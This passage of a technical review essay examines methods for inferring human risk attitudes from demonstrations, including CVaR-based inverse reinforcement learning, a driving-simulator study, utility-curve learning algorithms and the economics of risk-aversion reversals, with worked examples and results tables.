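The ratings now differ because the cautious driver gives extra weight to the worst outcome in each case, while the pessimistic driver thinks braking is likely in both. The pessimistic driver is therefore less worried about losing a leader that doesn't brake.

A well-known puzzle about urns has the same structure. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins $10, and no single belief about the second urn explains both choices. Singh and colleagues call this aversion to ambiguity, meaning unknown odds, and count it as an advantage of coherent risk measures that they can represent it with a set of probability distributions. But a set fitted to someone's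 choices may therefore reflect caution, uncertainty about the odds, a mistaken belief, or some mixture of them. For example, a set that contains a single wrong distribution still defines a valid coherent risk measure, and it describes a risk-neutral person who is misinformed.

Economists have the same problem with insurance. Customers who act as though a 3% risk were 7% may be mistaken about the risk or may give it extra weight. In *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) show that the two explanations can't be told apart when a single loss either happens or doesn't and is always the bad outcome. They can be told apart when there are several possible losses and the customer's choice affects which is worst.

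Barseghyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 customers who each bought two insurance policies and chose a deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) for each policy. Customers who gave extra weight to the worst outcomes tended to pick equal deductibles, and their two choices had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.05 for customers with mistaken beliefs. The mistaken-belief model could not reproduce the higher correlation. Even when fitted to the choices of the customers who overweighted bad outcomes, it produced a correlation of only 0.03.

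The customers were simulated, and the result depends on an assumed shape for the extra weights. Still, CVaR also weights outcomes by how bad they are relative to the others, so the approach should carry over to driving. It needs recordings in which braking is sometimes the worst thing the leader can do and sometimes not, and it has to assume that a driver's beliefs don't change from one situation to the next. The problem also arises under expected utility theory, where people's attitudes to risk may differ because of their utility curves or their beliefs, as Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues note in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*.

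### From choices to a set of probabilities

Suppose the learner knows the driver's costs and wants to find the risk envelope. The learner starts with every possible distribution and removes those that the driver's choices contradict.

For example, suppose the driver could hang back at a guaranteed cost of 4 but follows closely. The driver must have rated close following at 4 or less, so the envelope can't contain braking probabilities above 0.4, and the learner removes them all. If the driver hangs back instead, the envelope must contain some probability of at least 0.4. But that choice doesn't show how much higher the envelope goes, so the learner removes nothing.

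Many real choices are continuous, such as how hard to press the brake. For these choices, the learner assumes the chosen action was the best available and calculates the highest rating the driver could have given it. Any distribution that would make the average cost higher than that rating can't be in the envelope. The calculation is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

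If the driver makes no errors, the remaining set always contains the true set. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, Singh and colleagues came close to the true set after about 20 choices. They also proved that the learner will eventually predict every choice correctly if the costs are strictly convex and it sees unlimited error-free choices from all kinds of situations. The proof doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the true set.

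Because the learner starts with every distribution, it treats everyone as extremely cautious until their choices show otherwise, so a shortage of data can look like extreme caution. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, tested an earlier version of the method on ten people playing a driving game with a joystick. For one participant, the learner had removed hardly any distributions, and its average prediction error was 11.6, against 5.6 for a risk-neutral model. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this participant needed more training data.

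The removals are also permanent. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the method can't adjust if a driver changes from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through. A single slip could likewise remove the true probabilities, which is a serious weakness when demonstrators are tired or careless.

In practice the learner rarely knows the costs. Singh and colleagues represent them as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the leader and the jerkiness of the ride, and try to infer the weights as well. This is hard because only the product of a weight and a probability affects the choice, just as 0.5 × 10 and 0.3 × 16.7 both gave 5 in the table. Because the weights must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities, the learner can estimate them separately, but only approximately.

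In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) object that this approach does not distinguish the reward from the way the person makes decisions. Singh and colleagues object that Ratliff and Mazumdar's method requires the risk measure to be known in advance. Both criticisms seem right. Fixing the risk measure makes the reward easier to identify, but it assumes the demonstrator's risk attitude instead of inferring it.

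Driving adds another difficulty because a driver prepares for several things the leader might do, but the recording shows only the driver's reaction to the one that happened. This makes the exact method impractical for a driver who thinks more than one manoeuvre ahead. Singh and colleagues therefore switched to maximum likelihood, which looks for the costs and probabilities that make the observed driving most probable.

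They first grouped each driver's own steering and pedal movements into 15 typical manoeuvres lasting 1.5 seconds, plus 5 coarser ones for the next 1.5 seconds. For each manoeuvre, the program calculates the highest average cost that any probabilities in a trial set would give, taking into account what the driver could do next. To keep the problem manageable, the set is defined by an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each thing the leader might do. The Boltzmann model then converts the calculated costs into the chance that the driver picks each manoeuvre. Finally, the program adjusts the cost weights and the probability limits to improve the fit.

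With the Boltzmann model, the method can allow for inconsistent choices. If β = 1 and hanging back has a certain cost of 4, the cautious driver from the table follows closely 27% of the time, and a risk-neutral, well-informed driver does so 73% of the time. Seeing the demonstrator follow closely once is therefore 2.7 to 1 evidence against the cautious driver, whereas the exact method would rule that driver out. But the learner's set of candidates is no longer guaranteed to contain the true one.

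### The driving game

Singh and colleagues tested this version on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants had to follow an erratic leader as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader did nothing, accelerated or braked with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. After a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute for training data and another for test data.

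The risk-neutral benchmark also used the Boltzmann model and fitted its own cost weights, but it assumed that drivers knew the leader's true probabilities. The table shows how much smaller the risk-sensitive model's prediction errors were than the benchmark's on the test drive. Negative numbers mean the benchmark did better.

| Participant | Distance behind leader | Relative forward speed | Relative sideways position |
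|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.0% | −2.7% |
| 4 | 2.6% | −0.3% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 10.4% | 21.4% |

The risk-sensitive model improved distance predictions by 22% for participant 2, whom Singh and colleagues describe as highly risk-averse, and by about 11% on average across all ten participants. Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. The fitted set gave braking a probability between roughly 0.5 and 0.85, far above the true 0.3. Once, when the cars were less than four lengths apart, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted, with a probability of about 0.89, that the participant would brake. The risk-neutral model's most probable prediction was that the participant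 would move even closer. The risk-sensitive model made its worst mistakes when the cars were five or six lengths apart and little was at stake.

Participant 4 drove about three car lengths behind, and the fitted set showed no marked bias or uncertainty, so Singh and colleagues call this driver risk-neutral. For Participant 5, the fitted set gave very little probability to the leader braking and a wide range of probabilities to it accelerating. Singh and colleagues say that uncertainty about acceleration led this driver to brake in advance to keep a safe distance, but it isn't clear why someone who hardly expected the leader to brake would do that.

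These improvements are real, since the test drives weren't used to fit the models. But they don't show that the method measured attitudes to risk, because nobody told the participants how likely each manoeuvre was. The risk-sensitive model could fit drivers who were cautious or who misjudged these probabilities, and the benchmark could fit neither. A fairer comparison would have included a risk-neutral model with adjustable beliefs about the probabilities. If that model had predicted participant 2 just as well, we wouldn't need to assume that this driver was cautious.

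The fitted set for participant 2 suggests that mistaken belief was at least part of the explanation. The CVaR set contains the true probabilities for any value of α, so a well-informed driver using CVaR would have a set that includes 0.3 for braking. Participant 2's lower limit for braking was about 0.5. This evidence is weak, because the lower limit affects choices only when something other than braking would be worse, and a minute of driving may contain few such moments.

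Participants did, however, have a good opportunity to learn the odds. The leader would have braked about 12 times in a minute, and an attentive driver would probably not have mistaken 30% for 50% or more. All the participants also saw the same sequence of manoeuvres, so chance events in the game did not cause the differences between them. They may still have started with different expectations about erratic drivers, or paid different amounts of attention.

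A mistaken belief is more plausible in the earlier joystick game, where the leader slowed down in only 2.5% of its two-second manoeuvres. Nearly half of all one-minute recordings would contain no slowdown, so participants mostly had to guess how likely one was. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for eight of the ten participants, but it still underestimated how far one very cautious participant would pull back. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this participant may have overestimated how much the leader would slow down. That would be a mistaken belief about the size of the danger, which the method cannot represent because it allows only for distorted probabilities.

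The sideways errors are another reason for doubt. Singh and colleagues say that the main source of risk was the leader's braking and acceleration, so a model of risk attitudes should mainly improve predictions of distance and forward speed. Yet the average improvement in sideways position was also 11%. The risk-sensitive model's extra flexibility may therefore have helped for reasons that have little to do with risk, although the sideways errors were small in absolute terms, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres, and Singh and colleagues treat the models as comparable there.

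### What a reckless driver would look like

Singh and colleagues say that coherent risk measures cover everything from risk-neutral to worst-case attitudes. That range leaves out people who give up some average reward to take a risk, as the reckless driver in the first section seemed to do. For that driver, hanging back was worth 1. Following closely was worth 2 without a crash and −60 with one, and the chance of a crash was 2%, so it was worth 0.76 on average. CVaR can only increase the weight on the crash, so no value of α makes following closely the better choice. At α = 0.5, for example, the weight doubles to 4% and the value of following closely falls to −0.48.

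A learner that assumes CVaR and sees this driver follow closely must therefore explain the choice another way, either as a slip or as a sign that the driver minds crashing less. Under the second explanation, the more cautious the learner assumes the driver to be, the lower the crash cost it infers. It infers a cost of less than 48 if it assumes α = 1, as in the first section, and less than 23 if it assumes the more cautious α = 0.5.

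Other coherent risk measures can explain the reckless driving differently. The set of probabilities doesn't have to contain the true ones, so it can be a single distribution in which the crash risk is below 1.6%. With a crash cost of 60, following closely is then the better choice. This model treats the reckless driver as a risk-neutral optimist, which is correct if the driver underestimates the danger, but a driver who knows the odds and accepts them would behave the same way.

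Optimism can't explain every kind of recklessness, and no coherent risk measure describes a person who simply likes risk. Suppose someone would rather pay 10 or nothing on a fair coin flip than pay 5 for certain, whether heads or tails is the losing side. An optimist about heads would like only the gamble in which tails loses. Together, the two gambles cost exactly 10 however the coin lands. By subadditivity, the risk measure's ratings of the two gambles must add up to at least 10, so they can't both be below 5, as this person's preferences require.

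The restriction is even tighter for law-invariant measures, such as CVaR. *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces* (2014) defines a measure as law invariant if it gives the same rating to any two costs with the same distribution. The two coin gambles therefore get the same rating, so neither can be below 5, which excludes even the optimist.

The method may also describe a reckless driver as risk-neutral. A risk-neutral driver gives a 2% chance of a crash its full weight, while a driver who disregards it has the systematic bias described in the first section. Majumdar and colleagues don't make this distinction when they write that in risk-neutral behaviour "low probability (but high cost) events are largely disregarded". Staying close to the leader in these games doesn't show which kind of driver a participant is, especially since the instructions asked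 for it and a crash hurt nobody.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives robots a model of human choice based on prospect theory, which can represent risk seeking as well as risk aversion.

### Copying a demonstrator's risks

Some methods aim to reproduce the demonstrator's pattern of good and bad outcomes without explaining it. Many build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Ordinary GAIL can match the demonstrator's average outcome but still copy the rare disasters badly. Lacotte and colleagues prove that if the two patterns of behaviour differ by a small amount δ, their CVaRs (the averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes) can still differ by δ/α, or 20δ when α = 0.05.

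The algorithm in *RAIL* (2017) penalises the learner's CVaR. Lacotte and colleagues object that it compares the learner's risk with the demonstrator's average and so ignores how much risk the demonstrator took. Their method minimises the average cost while requiring a CVaR no worse than the demonstrator's. They tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole despite random shoves, scoring each policy by its average cost plus half its CVaR at α = 0.3, so lower scores are better. The demonstrator scored −479, their method −425, the *RAIL* algorithm −398 and GAIL −350. On a simulated hopping robot, their method and the *RAIL* algorithm did about equally well.

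With a reckless demonstrator, this requirement stops the learner from taking greater risks than the demonstrator but places no limit on how safe it can be. An engineer may want that, but we can infer little about the demonstrator's attitude to risk from a safe policy learned this way. The researchers also chose α themselves.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that the average and one CVaR capture only a small part of a person's risk attitude. They propose matching the whole distribution of total rewards, which also brings the learner's CVaR close to the person's at every α. This requires a policy that depends on the reward collected so far, since people may take more or fewer risks after a bad start. Their main algorithms assume the learner already knows the reward. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,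 infer the reward, including its random variation, but fix the risk measure in advance, using CVaR with α = 0.05 in most experiments. With that setting, the method would treat even a reckless driver as planning for the worst 5% of cases.

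## Inferring a utility curve from a sequence of choices

Coherent risk measures can't describe someone who likes risk, but a utility curve can, because it can bend either way. A concave curve, which flattens as rewards grow, describes a person who avoids risk, and a convex curve, which steepens, describes a person who seeks it. Methods based on utility curves fit a curve that explains the demonstrator's choices, without changing the probabilities.

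### Fitting a curve of a chosen form

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar fit several families of curve, including one from prospect theory:

v(y) = a × y^c for a gain of y

v(y) = −b × y^d for a loss of y

Raising b makes losses weigh more. If c and d are below 1, as experiments on one-off choices usually find, the person is cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss.

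A gain or loss here is a surprise, meaning the reward just received, plus the discounted value of what can follow, minus the value the person had placed on the action. The value of an action is the number that makes v average to zero over all possible surprises.

The driver can hang back for a certain outcome of 1. If we measure outcomes from that 1, following closely gives a gain of 1 when the trip is uneventful and a loss of 61 when there is a crash, and it is the better choice if the average of v is positive. If a, b, c and d are all 1, the average is 0.98 − 0.02 × 61 = −0.24, and the driver hangs back. With both exponents at 0.8, the crash counts as a loss of about 27, the average rises to 0.44, and the driver follows closely. Doubling b, the weight on losses, lowers the average to −0.09, and the driver hangs back again. The curve can therefore describe a reckless driver who knows the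 true odds, but a single choice isn't enough to determine the exponents and the weight on losses separately.

To fit the parameters, the program starts from a guess, calculates the value of every action, and uses the Boltzmann model to convert these values into choice probabilities. It then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the recorded actions, adjusts the parameters to raise that probability, and repeats. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the derivatives needed for this step exist for almost all parameter values if the curve is never infinitely steep. The standard prospect-theory curve is infinitely steep at zero when an exponent is below 1, so they also offer a slightly shifted version.

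In Ratliff and Mazumdar's method, the analyst must choose the family of utility curves and supply the reward, but the data determine how much the curve bends. Singh and colleagues' objection that the method needs the risk measure in advance is therefore only partly right. In their experiments, Ratliff and Mazumdar fixed β at 4, the discount factor at 0.95 and the reference point at zero, although the method can in principle estimate the first two.

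The tests used only simulated demonstrators. With 1,000 recorded runs on a small grid of good and bad squares, the learner misplaced less than 5% of the choice probability on average. A more realistic test gave the learner the wrong family of curves. The demonstrator was cautious about gains and gambled on losses, while the learner assumed an exponential curve, which bends only one way. The learner misplaced 5.4% of the probability, compared with 1.5% when it used the right family, but it still predicted the demonstrator's most likely route, so a correct route prediction is weak evidence that the curve is right.

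### When earlier winnings change the choice

In that model, past winnings do not affect the next choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that they often do. In their example, someone can either take a safe €50 or make a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000.

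One utility curve can explain both choices. Suppose the gamble pays out half the time and the utility of money is the square root of the total.

| Already earned | Safe €50 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √50 = 7.07 | ½√150 = 6.12 |
| €1,000 | √1,050 = 32.40 | ½(√1,150 + √1,000) = 32.77 |

In general, Lazzati and Metelli assume that the person chooses the policy with the highest average value of

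U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

where H is the number of steps and each reward r lies between 0 and 1. The curve U always rises, and fixing U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H sets its scale. If U is a straight line, this is ordinary IRL. Otherwise the best action can depend on the past, but only through the total earned so far, so a planner has to keep track of just one extra number.

Ignoring that number can be costly. Suppose a coin toss first gives someone 1 or nothing, and they then choose between a certain 0.5 and a 65% chance of 1. Their utilities for totals of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.99. If they make the same choice whichever way the coin landed, their average utility is 2.6. If they play safe after losing the toss and gamble after winning it, the average is 3.0. (Lazzati and Metelli put the difference at 0.5, but the equation behind that figure has no solution, and the values they give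 produce 0.4.)

For a driver, the total might include minutes gained or lost so far, and someone running late may take a gap in traffic that they would refuse when early. In the first section, the late driver was breaking a norm that they accept. A learner that fits a curve to total reward cannot represent such a norm, so it could wrongly infer that the driver's taste for risk grows as time runs out.

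If every action has a certain result, how the utility curve bends has no effect on the choice. Anyone choosing between a sure total of 3 and a sure total of 5 takes the 5. Recordings of such a task, however many, would therefore reveal nothing about the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

### Curves that fit the same choice

A learner could try to infer the curve from a known reward, the reward from a known curve, or both at once. Lazzati and Metelli tackle the first of these problems, which they call utility learning. Even with the reward given, one environment usually leaves many curves in the feasible set. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two gambles:

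| | Total of 1 | Total of 1.5 | Total of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.35 |
| Gamble B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.40 |

The person picks A, giving up 0.05 on average for a chance of 2. Since U(2) = 2, this is the right choice for any rising curve with

U(1.5) ≤ ⅔ × (1 + U(1)).

That rules out the straight line, for which U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.5. But it allows a curve with U(1) = 0.5 and U(1.5) = 0.9, and one with U(1) = 1.2 and U(1.5) = 1.4. A choice between a certain 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing would distinguish these two curves. The gamble has a utility of 1 on both, so someone with the first curve would gamble and someone with the second would take the certain 1.

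Lazzati and Metelli prove that feasible curves can disagree in this way when either the probabilities or the rewards change. The choice of curve can matter even if nothing changes and the learner only imitates. In another of their examples, the person chooses a guaranteed 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One feasible curve gives the two options equal utility, so a learner using it could choose the gamble instead. On another, the person values 0.5 almost as much as 1, and gambling lowers the person's utility by 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2.

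### What would identify the curve

Watching the same person in several environments narrows the set of feasible utility curves, because the curve must fit the person's choices in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that only one curve remains if the learner sees the person's best actions under all possible probabilities and rewards, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. When two actions are equally good, the learner must see both.

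The proof uses the standard gamble, an established way of measuring utility. It offers the person a sure total or a gamble between a higher and a lower one, and varies the chance of the higher total until the two options are equally good. For a task with two steps, three such gambles give

U(1.5) = q₁ × 2 + (1 − q₁) × U(1)

U(1) = q₂ × U(1.5) + (1 − q₂) × U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃ × U(1)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the chances at which the person is indifferent. There are three equations and three unknowns. A risk-neutral person is indifferent at 0.5 each time, which gives U(1) = 1. Someone who needs chances of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.71 has U(1) of about 1.4 and is risk averse. Once we know U(1), one further gamble gives the utility of any other total.

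This theorem describes an ideal that can't be approximated in driving or surgery, since nobody can adjust a real crash risk until the driver is indifferent to it. It also assumes that the person knows the odds. Suppose a risk-neutral pessimist believes that a true 60% chance is only 50%. All three indifference points move to 0.6, and the equations give U(1) = 1.38, so the inferred curve is cautious even though the person is risk-neutral. Further gambles might reveal the mistake, but only if no single curve could fit them all.

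### Two algorithms

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. For finite records, Lazzati and Metelli provide one algorithm that tests a given curve and another that finds one.

The testing algorithm, CATY-UL, first tries every action in every situation equally often to estimate where each leads. It works out from the demonstrations how often the person finished with each total reward, rounded to a grid, and calculates the average utility of those totals under the curve being tested. It then computes the highest achievable average utility, using a planner that tracks the reward so far. The difference between the two averages is the utility the person would have lost if the curve were theirs. The algorithm adds up these differences across environments and accepts the curve if the sum is no more than a chosen threshold.

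The search algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, estimates where actions lead in the same way and then works as follows:

1. Start with any permitted curve.
2. In each environment, compute the best policy for that curve and simulate it many times to find how often it finishes with each total.
3. Lower the curve at totals which that policy reaches more often than the demonstrator did, and raise it at totals which the demonstrator reached more often.
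4. Replace the result with the nearest curve that never falls, has the right endpoints and is nowhere too steep.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally return the average of all the curves.

If a cautious demonstrator often finishes with middling totals, for example, step 3 raises the middle of the curve and makes it more concave.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that both algorithms work with high probability, given enough data. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many demonstrations to test one curve, and about 16 times as many to find a curve or to guarantee correct answers for a whole set of curves.

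### Fifteen people and a five-move game

Lazzati and Metelli tested their model on 15 lab members, who described how they would play a game with five moves and four levels. At each move, a player could stay put for a payment, try to climb a level for no payment, or take double the payment and risk falling a level. Attempts to climb succeeded a third of the time, and players who took the double payment fell a fifth of the time. The game began on the second-lowest level, where the payments were €30 and €60. On the top level, they were €500 and €1,000.

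The 15 participants knew all the odds and payments. They said what they would do in 33 situations, which differed in level, number of moves left and money earned so far. Ten gave answers that depended on the money earned.

Lazzati and Metelli take this as support for their model, since earlier IRL models do not allow for such behaviour. But a careless participant who answered some questions at random would probably also choose differently at €30 and €60, and so appear to act on accumulated reward. A stronger test would check whether people changed their answers in a consistent direction as their earnings rose, and whether they gave the same answers a week later.

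The researchers also measured how much of the best achievable utility each participant would have given up under a given utility curve. They tried three common curves, plus an individual curve for each participant based on lottery questions. In these, participants had stated what chance of winning €5,000 would be just as attractive as each of eight amounts from €10 to €2,000. The table shows the average loss and three individual cases. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the loss from taking a guaranteed €50 when a guaranteed €100 is on offer.

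| Curve | Average of 15 | Participant 2 | Participant 4 | Participant 10 | Certain €50 over €100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 28% | 58% | 1% | 56% | 50% |
| Square root (risk averse) | 13% | 28% | 1% | 25% | 29% |
| Square (risk seeking) | 45% | 86% | 1% | 88% | 75% |
| Participant's own, from lotteries | 22% | 76% | 0% | 2% | – |

Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the square-root curve describes people better than the straight line does, but the last column gives reason to doubt this. Taking €50 over €100 is a blunder that no attitude to risk can explain, yet it too produces the smallest loss on the square-root curve and the largest on the square. A flatter curve makes any shortfall look smaller, so at least part of the square-root curve's advantage comes from how the researchers measured fit.

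On average, the participants' own curves fitted worse than a single square-root curve used for everyone, although participant 10's fitted very well. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply the risk attitude they show in single lotteries across a sequence of five moves, and that the square root may suit this game without suiting others. All four curves fitted participant 4's answers almost perfectly, so we can learn very little about that person's attitude to risk from those answers. The researchers ran their search algorithm on participant 10's answers three times, each time starting from a different curve, and it returned similar shapes at different heights.

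### What happens to mistakes

The model's main limitation when applied to reckless or inconsistent demonstrators is that it assumes the reward is known and the demonstrator is optimal. If either assumption is wrong, the error distorts the inferred utility curve or leaves no curve that fits the choices.

Knowing the reward in the driving example means already knowing how bad a crash is for the driver compared with hanging back. If a crash is worth −40 to a risk-neutral driver but the analyst sets it at −60, the driver will appear to seek risk by following closely.

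Slips have a different effect. Suppose someone with no earnings takes the safe €50 nine times and gambles once by accident. A learner that assumes every choice was optimal must infer that the person valued the two options equally, just as it would for someone who gambled half the time. If the slip is instead to take a certain €50 over a certain €100, no utility curve that rises with money fits the choices.

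A higher threshold lets the algorithms tolerate such errors, but it also accepts more utility curves. If the demonstrator is tired, the analyst would have to choose between a threshold that rejects the true curve and one that accepts many false ones.

### Matching outcomes without a curve

A learner doesn't have to assume that the demonstrator is optimal if it only has to reproduce the demonstrator's pattern of good and bad outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can match the whole distribution of total rewards with a simple policy, which copies how often the demonstrator took each action given the situation, the step and the total reward so far. The match is exact even if the demonstrator acted on mood, fatigue or superstition, but the policy then reproduces the consequences of those too.

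One of their algorithms, RS-BC, estimates these frequencies directly from the recordings, after rounding the totals to a grid. The other, RS-KT, requires knowledge of where every action leads. It estimates the demonstrator's distribution of totals and uses a linear program to find a policy with the closest distribution.

The researchers compared both with behavioural cloning, which copies actions without regard to the total so far, in 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps. The table shows the distance between the demonstrator's distribution of totals and the learner's, which is roughly the average amount the totals would have to shift to turn one into the other.

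| Method | 20 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations | 10,000 from a demonstrator who ignores earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.003 |

Behavioural cloning hardly improved after a few hundred demonstrations, because it can't represent a demonstrator who reacts to past earnings. For a demonstrator who doesn't react to them, it was slightly better than the new methods and much simpler. When rounding used a much coarser grid, RS-KT's distance after 10,000 demonstrations rose to 0.106, which is worse than behavioural cloning's.

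In larger environments, RS-KT should need far less data than RS-BC, because the number of demonstrations it requires doesn't grow with the number of states or actions. With 300 states, RS-BC was still off by 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. To save computing time, Lazzati and Metelli did not run all of RS-KT at that size, but its estimate of the demonstrator's distribution was off by only 0.008. All these tests were simulations. Both methods also recover the demonstrator's policy rather than their attitude to risk, so they can't be used to predict what the demonstrator would do if the risks changed.

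Wu and colleagues object that IRL also needs the demonstrator's results to be better than the learner's under the inferred reward, which matching a distribution leaves out. Their method, distributional IRL, compares the two sets of results using stochastic dominance. One distribution of total reward dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold. Everyone whose utility rises with reward then likes the dominant distribution at least as much as the other, so the learner doesn't need to know the demonstrator's utility curve.

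The method alternates between two steps to infer a reward that varies at random. First it adjusts the reward distribution to reduce violations of dominance, while keeping it close to a starting assumption. Then it improves the learner's policy under the preset risk measure. Wu and colleagues prove that this process converges, report state-of-the-art results on simulated robot control, and also apply the method to neurobehavioural recordings. They describe the risk measure mainly as a means of learning the reward distribution, so the method isn't meant to discover the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

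Dominance is a demanding standard for a reckless demonstrator. Following closely dominates a certain 1 only if even a crash is worth at least 1. The method penalises violations but doesn't forbid them, so the learned reward need not go that far, but the penalty pushes it in that direction. Raising the value of a crash from −60 to −40 reduces the violation from 0.02 × 61 = 1.22 to 0.02 × 41 = 0.82. If the learner's policy is to hang back while the driver follows closely, the method can always improve the fit by making the crash less bad, even if the driver fully minds crashing and has simply accepted the risk.

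## Random error and fatigue mistaken for risk attitude

A method that assumes people choose without error can fit the wrong utility curve to someone who usually plays safe but occasionally gambles by mistake. An obvious remedy is to estimate two numbers for each person, one for risk attitude and one for random error. Economists have done this with choices between lotteries for decades and have found the two hard to separate.

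### Anne, Bob and the size of the stakes

Economists mostly use two families of utility curve, each with a single coefficient a. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), the utility of an amount of money x is

u(x) = (x^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a)

or the natural logarithm of x when a = 1. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), it is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a

In both the CRRA and CARA families, a higher value of a means more risk aversion. Someone with a CRRA curve who would give up a tenth of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk would still give up a tenth if every prize tripled. Someone with a CARA curve who would give up $1 to avoid the risk would still give up $1 if every prize rose by $100.

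Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, describe two imaginary people with CRRA utility curves, Anne with a coefficient of 0.8 and Bob with 0.3. Anne would accept about $7.14 and Bob about $7.68 in place of an even chance of $4 or $12, which is worth $8 on average, so Anne is the more risk-averse. When each compares the utilities of two options, a normally distributed random error distorts the comparison, with a variance of 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob.

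The table shows the model's prediction of how often each will choose the sure amount. The utility gap, calculated from the formula above, is the utility of the sure amount minus the average utility of the gamble.

| Choice | Anne's gap | Anne plays safe | Bob's gap | Bob plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or an even chance of $4 or $12 | 0.17 | 60% | 0.17 | 57% |
| $24, or an even chance of $12 or $36 | 0.21 | 62% | 0.37 | 65% |

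Anne plays safe more often at the lower stakes, as she should, but Bob does once the stakes triple. Another of their examples shows a larger change. When the choice is between a sure $14 and an even chance of $6 or $22, Anne is predicted to play safe 64% of the time and Bob 63%. With tripled stakes, the predictions are 68% for Anne and 77% for Bob.

Multiplying every amount by k multiplies a CRRA utility gap by k^(1−a). Tripling the stakes therefore multiplies Anne's gap by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16. Their errors stay the same size, so Bob's choices become precise much faster than Anne's as the stakes grow. In the first example, the order switches when the stakes are about 1.96 times the original. With CARA curves, adding a large enough sum to every prize also switches the order.

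So the model implies that the people most inclined to play safe for small sums are the least inclined to for larger ones. Sung and Wincelberg call this a reversal and consider it implausible as a general rule. The reversal also makes the estimates depend on the stakes. An analyst who saw only the high-stakes choices in the table would correctly estimate that Anne is more risk-averse than Bob, even though Bob plays safe more often in those choices.

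### Which curves cause reversals

Sung and Wincelberg prove that, for CRRA or CARA curves, no choice of smooth error distributions can rule out reversals. Whatever distribution each person has, there are two options with the same average, one more spread out than the other, for which the more risk-averse person chooses the safer option less often. The proof dilutes the riskier option until it is almost always identical to the safer one. The utility gaps are then so small that any smooth error distribution is close to a straight line across them, and only the ratio between the two people's gaps matters.

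Whether that ratio has a limit depends on how the two curves bend. The second derivative of a utility curve measures how sharply it bends at a given amount, and hence how much utility a small spread around that amount costs. For Bob relative to Anne, the ratio of second derivatives is

(0.3 / 0.8) × x^0.5

which is 0.75 at $4, 3.75 at $100 and 37.5 at $10,000. Since it has no upper limit, no fixed advantage in precision can keep Anne ahead of Bob.

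Their main theorem generalises this. If the ratio is unbounded, reversals occur even when error size varies between pairs of options, provided that similar pairs produce similar errors. If the ratio is bounded, some error levels produce no reversals. The proviso excludes one simple model, in which a person picks the worse option at a fixed rate however bad it is. That model produces no reversals if the more risk-averse person also errs less often.

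The theorem allows stakes to grow without limit, but real stakes are bounded. If no prize exceeds $36, the ratio for Anne and Bob never exceeds 2.25, and Sung and Wincelberg's proof implies that the order can't reverse if Anne is at least 2.25 times as precise as Bob. In the example she is only 1.41 times as precise. An analyst who knows the range of possible outcomes could impose such a condition, but would be assuming a link between caution and precision that should come from the data.

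Sung and Wincelberg prefer to change the curves. One suggestion is to fix two curves, one more sharply bent than the other, and describe each person by the weight on the more sharply bent one. Another is to use a family that includes ln(c + x), where a smaller c means more risk aversion. (Such families are called equicautious HARA utility.) If A is more risk-averse than B, the ratio of B's second derivative to A's is ((c_A + x) / (c_B + x))², which is always below 1. These curves make a consistent ranking possible but don't guarantee one, because Anne will still choose the safer option less often than Bob if she is careless enough.

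### Where to put the error

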